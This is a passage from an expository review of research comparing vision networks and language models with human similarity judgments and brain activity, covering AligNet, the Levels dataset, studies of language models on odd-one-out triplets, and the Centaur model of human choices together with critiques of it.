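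In an invented example, the teacher gives a probability of 0.8 to the pair of cat and fox and 0.1 to each pair that includes the starfish. A student that picks the cat as the odd one out gives 0.6 to fox and starfish, 0.3 to cat and fox, and 0.1 to cat and starfish. Its divergence from the teacher is 0.8 log(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.61. If training moves the student to 0.7 for cat and fox and 0.15 for each of the other pairs, the divergence falls to about 0.03. A student that minimised the first term perfectly would copy the teacher on every triplet, including those where the teacher mispredicts people's choices.

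Three of the students were ViTs of different sizes that had been trained on ImageNet labels. The others were CapPa, trained to write captions, DINOv1 and DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and a smaller SigLIP, trained on images with text. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, tests in its supplement whether the teacher was necessary. Two students were trained directly on THINGS, with many different settings. Almost all of these settings left the student worse than before at learning ImageNet categories from one example, and none matched AligNet even at predicting THINGS choices.

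The supplement also describes a control called UnaligNet. It follows the same procedure, except that the teacher is the original SigLIP-So400m, without the transformation fitted to human similarity judgments. Comparing students trained on the two versions therefore separates the effect of those judgments from the effect of learning from a strong network.

### Levels: testing three kinds of similarity

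The researchers collected a set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, to test agreement at different levels. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473, excluding those who failed easy check questions or often ran out of time. Each person judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people saw each triplet. The researchers balanced the sampling across 717 broader classes because ImageNet has so many dog breeds and bird species that random sampling would have shown them too often.

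Coarse-grained triplets showed images from three different categories, fine-grained triplets showed three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets showed two images from one category and one from another. People answered the class-boundary triplets fastest, with a median time of 2.04 seconds, compared with 3.07 seconds for fine-grained triplets and 3.25 seconds for coarse-grained ones.

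The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a network chose the same image as the majority of the five participants.

| Network | Coarse, original | Coarse, UnaligNet | Coarse, AligNet | Fine, original | Fine, UnaligNet | Fine, AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 57.8 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
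| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |
| SigLIP-B | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 60.9 |

AligNet raised every coarse-grained score, and networks that had started more than 20 points apart finished within three points of each other. For ViT-B and ViT-L, about two thirds of the gain also appeared with UnaligNet, so that share came from copying a better network. For DINOv2, UnaligNet made agreement worse. Compared with UnaligNet, the human-fitted teacher added 10 to 19 points on coarse-grained triplets but only 2 to 7 on fine-grained ones. Any fine-grained improvement is notable because the THINGS judgments mostly compare unrelated objects. But DINOv1's fine-grained score did not change, and none of the methods made a clear difference on older ratings of fruits, furniture and vegetables.

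On class-boundary triplets, the original networks ranged from 70.4% for CapPa to 93.7% for ViT-L. With AligNet they all scored between 93% and 94.3%.

The Levels photographs come from ImageNet, so these results also test how well the teacher extrapolates. The teacher matched the majority choice on 68.0% of coarse-grained triplets and 58.9% of fine-grained ones. Its labels were therefore informative, but they would often have differed from most people's choices, particularly within a category.

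The coarse-grained scores with AligNet exceed the human-to-human agreement of 61.9%, which Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated by comparing each participant's answer with the majority of the other four. A network that has learned the typical answer can predict a group's majority better than one member with individual habits can, so the higher scores don't show that the networks are more human than people. The paper's relative gains are also easy to misread because they depend on the original score. The largest, 93.5%, was for ViT-L, which originally scored 35.5%, barely above guessing.

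Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that handles text and images, scored 61.3% on coarse-grained triplets, below every student trained on AligNet. It also scored 61.3% on fine-grained triplets, higher than most of those students.

### Doubt in the same places

The researchers also compared the networks' uncertainty with people's hesitation. Their measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the three probabilities in a triplet:

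*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The entropy is 1.10 when all three pairs are equally likely, 0.80 for probabilities of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, and 0.11 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If a network is unsure about the same triplets as people, its entropy should be high for the triplets that people take a long time to answer.

For the original networks, the correlation between entropy and response time on coarse-grained triplets was between −0.01 and 0.18. AligNet raised it to between 0.48 and 0.51. The control, UnaligNet, produced a smaller increase, and for DINOv2 it lowered the correlation. The soft targets probably helped, since they gave the teacher information about close calls that single choices lack. Response time is only a rough sign of doubt. It correlated at 0.33 with how much the five participants disagreed about a coarse-grained triplet, although five answers are too few to measure disagreement well.

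This result is more useful to an overseer than a rise in average agreement. A network that assigned nearly equal probabilities to the possible answers in cases people find hard could refer those cases to a person. But the experiment measured only uncertainty about similarity, and did not test whether the network is also uncertain when it misclassifies an image.

### Performance on other tasks, and its costs

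Human-like similarity might also improve a network's ordinary classification. The researchers froze each network, trained a simple classifier on its representations with one labelled example per category, and tested it on ten image collections. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and collection. On photographs of pet breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose by a factor of 2.7.

They also tested distribution shift, where the images a system is used on differ from those it was trained on. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every network on all four BREEDS benchmarks. It also improved results by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

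In the one-example test, students trained on AligNet beat those trained on UnaligNet in 80 of 110 combinations, a statistically reliable advantage. But the two versions were much closer to each other than to the original networks. According to the supplement, the gains were largely due to the teacher network and the distillation method. Most of the improvement in learning from one example would therefore have occurred without any human similarity data, so it is poor evidence that becoming more human-like made the networks better.

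A ViT-B trained from random weights on AligNet alone did almost as well as the pretrained students on THINGS and on two of the BREEDS benchmarks. But on ImageNet with one example per category, it reached only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP of the same size. Performance on BREEDS thus seems to depend on the broad grouping that a network learns from AligNet, while other tasks seem to require knowledge it has to get from other training.

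The supplement reports a few losses in performance among the aligned models, most of them small, although the Max Planck Society's press release, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), states that there were none. SigLIP became slightly worse on blurred or otherwise corrupted images and on drawings and sculptures of objects. Alignment had a negligible or harmful effect on how SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, handled unusual ImageNet images. DINOv1 agreed less with people about which of two distorted image patches looks closer to the original.

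*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a different method. Training a small ViT on brain recordings raised its agreement with them from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its task accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks changed in the same directions. The drawbacks of making a network more humanlike look modest so far, but a developer would need to check them for each network and task.

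### Where AligNet and UnaligNet disagree most

The most direct test of what the human judgments changed used image pairs whose similarity differed between the two versions of ViT-B. Within each ImageNet category, the researchers looked for the pair that was much more similar in AligNet than in UnaligNet, and for the pair with the opposite pattern. They kept the 100 pairs with the largest differences in each direction. Then 49 people rated all 200 pairs from 1 to 5 for similarity of content, with instructions to ignore superficial visual features.

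The ratings correlated at 0.641 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.122 with UnaligNet's. The second correlation is not reliably different from zero (*p* = 0.087), so UnaligNet's similarities were roughly unrelated to the ratings on these pairs. All 49 participants gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together. The pairs that UnaligNet kept apart included photographs of the same kind of object, such as a golf cart or a red panda, that differed in style, colour or sharpness.

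This works like the controversial stimuli described earlier, because it compares two models where their predictions differ. It shows that the human-fitted teacher shifted ViT-B from style toward content, even within categories that the coarse THINGS judgments hardly cover. The correlations describe only pairs on which the two versions disagree, and the versions may agree well on ordinary pairs. The instructions also favoured AligNet, since participants who were free to consider colour and style might have rated some of UnaligNet's pairs higher.

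AligNet students may only imitate human choices more widely. Brain recordings can partly test this, because the training used no brain data. Mahner and colleagues compared nine AligNet networks with their originals. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity in IT rose from 0.352 to 0.404, and the networks' odd-one-out accuracy rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. In eight of the nine, the network's dimensions also became more universal, meaning that they recurred more widely in other networks. This suggests that the students acquired some of the organisation behind the human judgments. However, the comparison did not include UnaligNet, so copying a stronger teacher could explain part of the gain.

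Tuning a model to match human similarity judgments can make it worse at predicting brain activity. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) took models that predict a person's brain scans from images and tuned them to match human similarity judgments. Tuning to the individual's own judgments raised agreement with those judgments by an average of 190% and reduced the accuracy of the brain predictions by 9.2%. Tuning to the judgments of a population raised agreement by 119% and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. The loss of accuracy varied considerably between participants.

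Networks may not need human similarity data to reach this kind of agreement. For *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner trained hundreds of networks to sort images into very broad categories. These networks matched human similarity judgments more closely than any other model tested, including leading large ones. This result fits AligNet's premise that ordinary training neglects broad categories, but it suggests a much simpler fix.

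### Agreement is not yet interpretability

The *Nature* paper describes its method as a path toward more "interpretable" systems. Andrew Lampinen, one of the researchers, goes further in the press release, calling the new representations "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable". The Max Planck Society adds that AligNet makes AI less of a "black box".

The AligNet study offers some evidence that training a network toward human similarity makes its representations easier to understand. In plots of the two directions in which the representations vary most, the categories were mixed together before this training. Afterward, animals and food separated clearly from furniture, clothing and musical instruments, so a person can tell what the main directions distinguish. This is a small gain, because two directions out of hundreds reveal little about how the network reaches a particular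 answer, and the weak signals that such plots leave out can still affect its decisions.

Participants in the study judged images. They never saw a network's answers and were not asked to predict, explain or correct a network. The claim about interpretability is therefore inferred from similarity, and the inference is stronger for some of the four abilities that make up oversight than for others.

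Of the possible benefits of training networks toward human similarity judgments, better prediction of their behaviour is the most plausible. Someone who assumed that ViT-B would choose the same odd one out as most people would have been right on 36% of the coarse-grained Levels triplets before training and 68% after it. Imitation helps prediction by letting people use their own judgment as a model of the network, so their predictions would fail wherever the network still differs from people. An overseer is also more likely to need to know whether a network will recognise a pedestrian than which of three images it will choose as the odd one out.

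The study shows that developers can reorganise many networks in an intended direction and confirm the change on new human judgments, though this required millions of triplets and retraining. The gains in learning from one example suggest that a user might also teach a category to an aligned network more easily, although UnaligNet brought most of the same benefit. It is unknown whether AligNet makes a particular mistake easier to correct.

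Aligning a network with human judgments could make its errors easier or harder to catch. If it made fewer strange groupings, the remaining ones would stand out, but it might also acquire mistakes that seem natural to people. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable. They also list context and differences between individuals and cultures as limitations. Born and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, have since addressed context with the model described earlier, which used human-aligned networks from AligNet.

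*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) provides some independent support for a link with understanding. It finds that networks with better coarse-grained agreement tend to have features that people understand more easily. To test the claim for AligNet, researchers could show people examples of a network's answers and ask them to predict its answers to new images, including its mistakes. If people did better with AligNet than with both the original network and UnaligNet, the human judgments would have made the network easier to predict. If they did equally well with AligNet and UnaligNet, any improvement over the original network would be due to the stronger teacher.

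## Language models asked to make the same similarity judgments

To test a vision network on an odd-one-out triplet, researchers compute its choice from its embeddings. With a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, they can ask which item is the odd one out. They can therefore test it much as they test a person, even without access to its activations, but they still have to infer its representations from its answers.

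### Millions of answers from two early models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the THINGS triplets to OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. Their paper, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Gemini received photographs, as the human participants had. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition. The researchers collected about 4.7 million answers from each model and fitted SPoSE, the method used to produce the human embedding, to each set.

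The researchers chose to keep 66 dimensions for each model to match the human embedding, so the equal counts are not a finding. They judged 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's easy to name, compared with 62 of the human ones.

On new triplets, the embeddings predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's answers and 63.4% of Gemini's. These figures measure how well each embedding predicts its own model, not how often the model agrees with people. To find the highest accuracy an embedding could reach, the researchers put 1,000 triplets to each model between 14 and 25 times. These ceilings were 65.1% for ChatGPT and 73.8% for Gemini, which is surprisingly low given that the researchers had set the randomness of the models' outputs almost to zero.

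Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a dimension in the human embedding, as did 42 of Gemini's. All three embeddings had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but only the human one had separate dimensions for red, white and black. The models' embeddings divided categories more finely, with ChatGPT's, for example, having one dimension for wild animals and another for livestock.

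ChatGPT's gap on colour may come partly from the definitions the researchers gave it, which seldom mention colour. Du and colleagues expect that richer descriptions of each picture would bring its answers closer to people's. But Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimension for red or black. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar division across about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Models that learned from language alone captured much of what people know about a concept, but little of what they know through the senses and movement.

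Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. Neither model had judged those photographs, so the researchers fitted a regression that predicts an object's value on each dimension from the features of CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, and used it to estimate values for the new photographs. They then ran RSA in a small sphere around each point of the brain. ChatGPT's dimensions matched the brain activity about 60% as well as the human ones did, and Gemini's about 85% as well.

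CLIP's own features, reduced by the same method, matched the brain less well than Gemini's dimensions did, so CLIP alone does not explain the result. The comparison supports the view that Gemini's answers depend on properties that the brain also distinguishes. It does not show how Gemini represents those properties, because it did not include activations from Gemini or ChatGPT.

### When answers and activations disagree

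Researchers can measure both the answers and the activations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Du and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1, which processes only text, and Qwen2-VL, which also processes images. For each model, they built two similarity tables for 48 objects, one from the model's answers to every possible triplet and the other from the cosine similarities of its activations for single objects. The table here gives the correlations of these two similarity tables with each other and with the human one.

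| Model | Answers with activations | Answers with people | Activations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Llama's answers and activations correlate with each other at only 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. They may therefore carry different information, even though they resemble human judgments about equally well. In Qwen2-VL, the answers resemble human judgments far more closely than the activations do.

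Some disagreement is expected because the two measurements work differently. For Llama's activations, the researchers ran each object through the model separately and averaged the last layer's activations over all the words. When Llama answers a triplet, it processes all three descriptions together with the question, and its layers can strengthen some features and suppress others. The fitted weights of Peterson and colleagues had a similar effect on vision networks. Qwen2-VL's activations came only from the component that processes images, so the 0.38 partly reflects a comparison between the whole model and one of its parts.

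A model's answers can also change with the prompt, even when its weights stay the same. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer open-weight model, on 453,642 THINGS triplets. One prompt required an immediate answer, and the other required step-by-step reasoning first. The table gives the agreement with people's choices, which has a noise ceiling of 68.7%.

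| Size of Qwen3-VL | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% |

The largest of the three versions was the least human-like when it answered immediately and the most human-like when it reasoned first. On a scale from chance (0%) to the ceiling (100%), it scored about 11% when answering immediately and 62% when reasoning first. A score for the model would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

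Du and colleagues suggested that prompting a model with the attributes people use, such as "red", could bring its choices closer to theirs. E and colleagues tried a similar approach with the smallest version. For each triplet, they used the SPoSE embedding to find the dimension that most influenced the human choice, and told the model to reason only about that dimension. Agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Fine-tuning worked better. After training on 80,000 human choices, each with a reason that another language model had written, all three versions scored between 56% and 57%. E and colleagues report that the activations also moved closer to brain scans, but before drawing their brain maps they replaced every decline with a value near zero, so the maps can show only improvements.

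Other researchers have compared models' activations directly with human judgments or brain responses. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses concept representations derived from language models to predict THINGS choices, with accuracy below the human ceiling of 67.7%. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study by Ryskina and colleagues that located three brain regions that responded similarly to a concept whether people saw it in a sentence, a word cloud or a picture. RSA showed significant agreement between those regions and the internal geometry of 15 language and vision-language models. This is better evidence of shared representation than Du and colleagues' brain result because it uses the models' own activations, but it does not show that a model uses the shared geometry when it answers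 a question. An overseer who asks a model how it groups things could reach a different conclusion from one who inspects its activations, even if both are right about what they measured.

### Which ingredients make the answers more human-like

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open-weight models to find out which features of their design and training are associated with human-like concepts. The models ranged from about 100 million to 42 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 35,000 text-only questions about 128 of the THINGS objects. In each question, the model had to choose which of two objects was more similar to a third.

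From the answers they placed the 128 objects in a space of 30 dimensions, in which objects that a model often judged similar lie close together. They based the number of questions on an estimate of how many judgments such a space requires, which grows with the number of objects *n* and dimensions *d*:

*n* · *d* · log₂ *n* = 128 · 30 · 7 ≈ 26,900

They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's space to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score is

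*R*² = 1 − (squared distance left after fitting) / (total squared variation in the human space)

A perfect match scores 1. The table shows how each ingredient related to the score, first alone and then in a regression that included all of them.

| Ingredient | Alone | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | higher score | higher score, the strongest effect |
| Length of the vector for each word | *r* = 0.54 | higher score |
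| Number of attention heads | *r* = 0.52 | lower score |
| Number of parameters | *r* = 0.45 | no reliable effect |
| Width of the processing block in each layer | *r* = 0.40 | higher score |
| Longest text the model can process | *r* = 0.35 | higher score |
| Amount of training text | *r* = 0.33 | no reliable effect |
| Training on images | no effect | lower score |

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. With everything else held constant, it was associated with an *R*² 0.13 higher, and training on images with an *R*² 0.10 lower. The second figure is less certain because few of the models had trained on images. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from other words. The paper's abstract lists their size among the strongest predictors, but that effect disappeared in the regression. Repeating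 the analysis with 213 words for emotions gave similar results for instruction tuning and the number of heads.

A few developers publish their models at several stages of training, so the stages can be compared. In the next table, the second column shows results after training on example answers, the third after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

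| Model | Before | Example answers | Preferred answers | Checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |

All four models scored higher at the end than at the start, but Llama's score fell at the first stage and OLMo 7B's fell at the last. With such different patterns, four models are too few to attribute the overall gain to any one stage.

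Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. Their data also allow a simpler explanation, that a model without instruction tuning may have human-like concepts but answer badly because it does not reliably treat the prompt as a question. Random answers would scramble the space the researchers built from them. Consistent with this explanation, the scores correlated at 0.68 with a test of instruction following, although they correlated slightly more strongly with two tests of broad knowledge and reasoning (0.71 and 0.74).

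FastText, a much smaller and older system that assigns each word a fixed vector, scored notably high in the study. It takes no prompts, so errors in interpreting a question cannot lower its score. Several open-weight models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, despite doing much worse on standard benchmarks. The most capable model in the comparison was not the most human-like, which partly parallels the near-zero link between classification accuracy and human-likeness in vision networks. Across the open-weight models, however, better benchmark scores did go with more human-like answers.

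Comparing activations before and after instruction tuning would help show whether tuning improves a model's concepts or only its answering. The researchers chose not to use activations because no general way exists to decide which parts to compare in models with different designs. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that developers would have to train models that differ in one ingredient at a time to establish causes. Whether tuning changes concepts matters to an overseer because, if it improves only the answering, the model becomes easier to question but its concepts stay as foreign as before.

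### Ratings of words and rocks

Language models can also perform human tasks other than triplets. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) had models rate the similarity of word pairs from 0 to 100, then applied RSA to the ratings. Eight people had earlier rated how closely related the words were in the same 2,211 pairs, which were all the possible pairs of 67 words.

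The design came from "Turing experiments", in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants. Each run began by giving the model one of 24 combinations of title and surname, such as Dr. Nguyen or Ms. Garcia, to represent a different person. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed best with the human group, especially when it relied on text instead of images. But no model reproduced the differences among the human participants, and none agreed more than moderately with any one of them. This may be because changing the name is a poor way to simulate another person.

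The tasks so far use familiar objects, whose similarities people discuss in many of the texts that models learn from. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, instead used 360 photographs of rocks, whose differences are harder to put into words. Several vision-language models rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers used the order of the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated it to fit one that earlier researchers had built from human ratings.

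GPT-4o's space matched the human one closely on lightness (*r* = 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but poorly on whether a rock was reddish or greenish (0.32). When the researchers allowed ten dimensions before rotating, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The ratings already contained the information about hue, spread over directions that the smaller space left out, so a low correlation on one dimension can come from the analysis rather than the model.

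The wording of the prompt mattered less for GPT-4o than for Qwen3-VL. GPT-4o used the low end of the scale more than people do, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that encouraged it to use the middle. The new ratings were more spread out, but they still correlated at 0.92 with the original ones and produced a nearly identical space.

Sanders and colleagues then tested whether the spaces could predict a different kind of behaviour. In an older experiment, people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. The researchers modelled their choices with a standard theory in which a person compares a new item with remembered examples. The similarity of rocks *i* and *j* falls with their distance *d* in the space,

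*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*c* *d*ᵢⱼ)

and the probability of choosing a category depends on the total similarity to its examples:

P(*J* | *i*) = (1 − ε) *S*_J^γ / Σ *S*_K^γ + ε/10

*S*_J is the summed similarity of rock *i* to the examples in category *J*, and the sum in the denominator runs over all ten categories. The constant *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, γ sets how decisive people are, and ε is the share of guesses. If γ is 1 and ε is 0, people should call a rock granite 75% of the time when its summed similarity is 3 to the granites, 1 to the basalts and 0 to every other category.

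With only these three constants to adjust, the spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices substantially better than the space built from human similarity ratings. This is probably because the human ratings were noisy. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, whereas each model rated every pair. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a "denoised" version of human perception. The result is strong evidence that the models' ratings contain useful information about how people see rocks, because they predicted people's choices rather than more similarity ratings. However, it does not show whether people can predict the model, which is the direction that matters for oversight.

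### Whether concepts hold together across tasks

People can use one set of concepts for many purposes. Someone who rates a cobra and a python as similar will also list similar features for them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same holds for language models. The study used 30 concepts, half tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two items is more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7.

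For the human data, students in Belgium had listed the features in Dutch, and workers in the United States did the other two tasks in English. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, did all three tasks. For the first, the researchers had it list features of each of the 30 concepts, which produced 580 features in total, and then asked it whether each concept had each feature, as in "Are alligators ectothermic?". For every task, they arranged the concepts in a three-dimensional space. They then measured how much of the variation in one space's distances was explained by the distances in another.

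| Pair of tasks | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

Judgments from different groups of people thus agreed more across tasks than GPT-3's own judgments did. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the way a language model computes its representation of each word partly from the surrounding text. The model may therefore have no core of concepts that stays the same when the task changes.

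The table could also mean only that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. Both of its low figures involve ratings, while its features and triplets agreed about as well as the least consistent pair of human tasks. Its ratings also matched people worst, accounting for 14% to 51% of the variation in the three human spaces, while its features accounted for 78% to 89%. Pair ratings from FLAN-XXL, an open model from Google, did not even separate tools from reptiles. Step-by-step reasoning made concepts more consistent across tasks in only some models, and never as consistent as people's.

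GPT-3 and FLAN are even older than the models that Du and colleagues tested, so their results cannot be assumed to hold for current ones. Newer studies have had mixed results. GPT-4o rated rocks consistently under two prompts, and its ratings predicted how people would classify them, so it is probably no longer bad at using a rating scale. Qwen3-VL's choices on a single task, however, changed greatly with the prompt. Neither study repeated the test that Suresh and colleagues devised, in which one model performs several tasks with the same concepts. The result of that test matters to anyone who supervises a model by questioning it. If a model's concepts shift with the task, its similarity ratings for two drugs would be a poor guide to whether it will confuse them when it writes a prescription.

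## Centaur: a language model trained to predict human choices

Most of the language models in the previous section were trained on general text, so their agreement with human judgments was a by-product. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues instead trained a model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. They then tested whether this training also made the model's activations better at predicting human brain activity.

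### Ten million choices

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The participants gambled on slot machines, remembered letters, learned categories, planned routes to a reward or picked the odd one out from three THINGS objects. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, starting with the instructions and then describing what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened on each trial. A slot-machine session might record that someone pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing.

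Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added small trainable matrices to its layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation. If *X* is the input to a layer and *W* is the layer's original matrix, the output becomes

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

where *L*₁ has only eight columns, *L*₂ has only eight rows, and α sets the strength of the addition. If *W* had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million numbers, and the two new matrices together would contain 16,000. In Centaur, the additions amount to 0.15% of Llama's parameters. Training adjusted them to minimise the average of −log p(the choice a person made), the same measure of error that SPoSE and linear probing use. Only the key presses counted toward this average, so Centaur gained nothing by predicting the instructions or the feedback. It also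 gained nothing by making good choices, unless people had made them too.

### New people and altered tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which training also minimises, so lower is better. A choice that the model gave a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that it gave 0.1 scores 2.30. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Scores in different rows can't be compared because the tasks offer different numbers of options.

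| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score of 0.44 in the first row means that it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

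The second row covers the two-step task, in which a person picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other, and then asks one of two aliens for treasure. Psych-101 includes this version. The test kept the structure but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third test used a slot-machine-like task with three options. Psych-101 has versions with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Logical reasoning was the largest departure from the training data, since the researchers had deliberately excluded it. In six other new experiments, Centaur was reliably better than Llama in five, and the difference in the sixth could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.144).

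The comparison with the psychologists' models was somewhat unequal because each of those models used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to adapt to that person. In two experiments, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling because the usual estimate doesn't account for patterns across trials. When Centaur had to predict each choice separately in those experiments, its advantage over the psychologists' models disappeared.

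Centaur's improvement over Llama seems to come from the human data, since versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, reasoning or role-play predicted people's choices no better than the original. Studdiford and colleagues, by contrast, found that instruction tuning was associated with more human-like similarity judgments. The same kind of training can apparently bring a model closer to people on one task but not on another.

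### Choices without a task

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, if someone has pressed the same key ten times in a row, a model can predict the next press without knowing what the key does. In their tests, Centaur outperformed the psychologists' models even when the prompt described no task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

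Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time. They reasoned that if Centaur depended on understanding the task, its predictions should become much less accurate in the first two conditions, and it should always choose J in the third.

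Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false ones. Given only the key presses, it beat them on two. But changing the original prompt made its predictions significantly worse in every comparison. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the prompt still contained the record of a person who had been pressing other keys as well as J. Anyone asked to predict that person's next choice would be right to ignore an order the person was plainly not following. The result matters more if a researcher wants to use Centaur as a simulated participant, since a real participant given the order would presumably obey it. It also matters for correcting language models. People usually do this by telling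 the model what to do differently, and a model trained to continue a record of behaviour may give the record more weight than the instruction.

An outside researcher quoted by Live Science thought the experiment shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the wider project, because it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full prompt. The study also did not explain Centaur's success on experiments outside its training data.

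A fuller test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) gives some support to defenders of this approach. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different kinds of information from the prompts of 27 experiments. In one condition, they kept the layout and the person's choices but replaced the details of what the person saw and what feedback they received with generic placeholders. This erased 75.7% of the models' gains from training and left them performing below chance, so choice history alone cannot account for their accuracy.

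They also shuffled the order of trials. This hardly changed predictions in a task with independent trials, but it did change them in a task where each trial depended on earlier responses. A model that treated every session as a string of key presses would not be expected to show this difference. The tests used other models with the same training data and objective as Centaur, not Centaur itself. Such models most likely use information about the task where it helps and rely on patterns in the response sequence where those predict well enough.

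### From matching choices to matching brains

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal representations with human brain activity, using scans from 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one. They ran Centaur on the same sessions and recorded its activations before each choice and after each outcome. For every person and brain region, they used two blocks of the scan to fit a linear regression predicting brain activity from Centaur's activations, then tested it on a third block.

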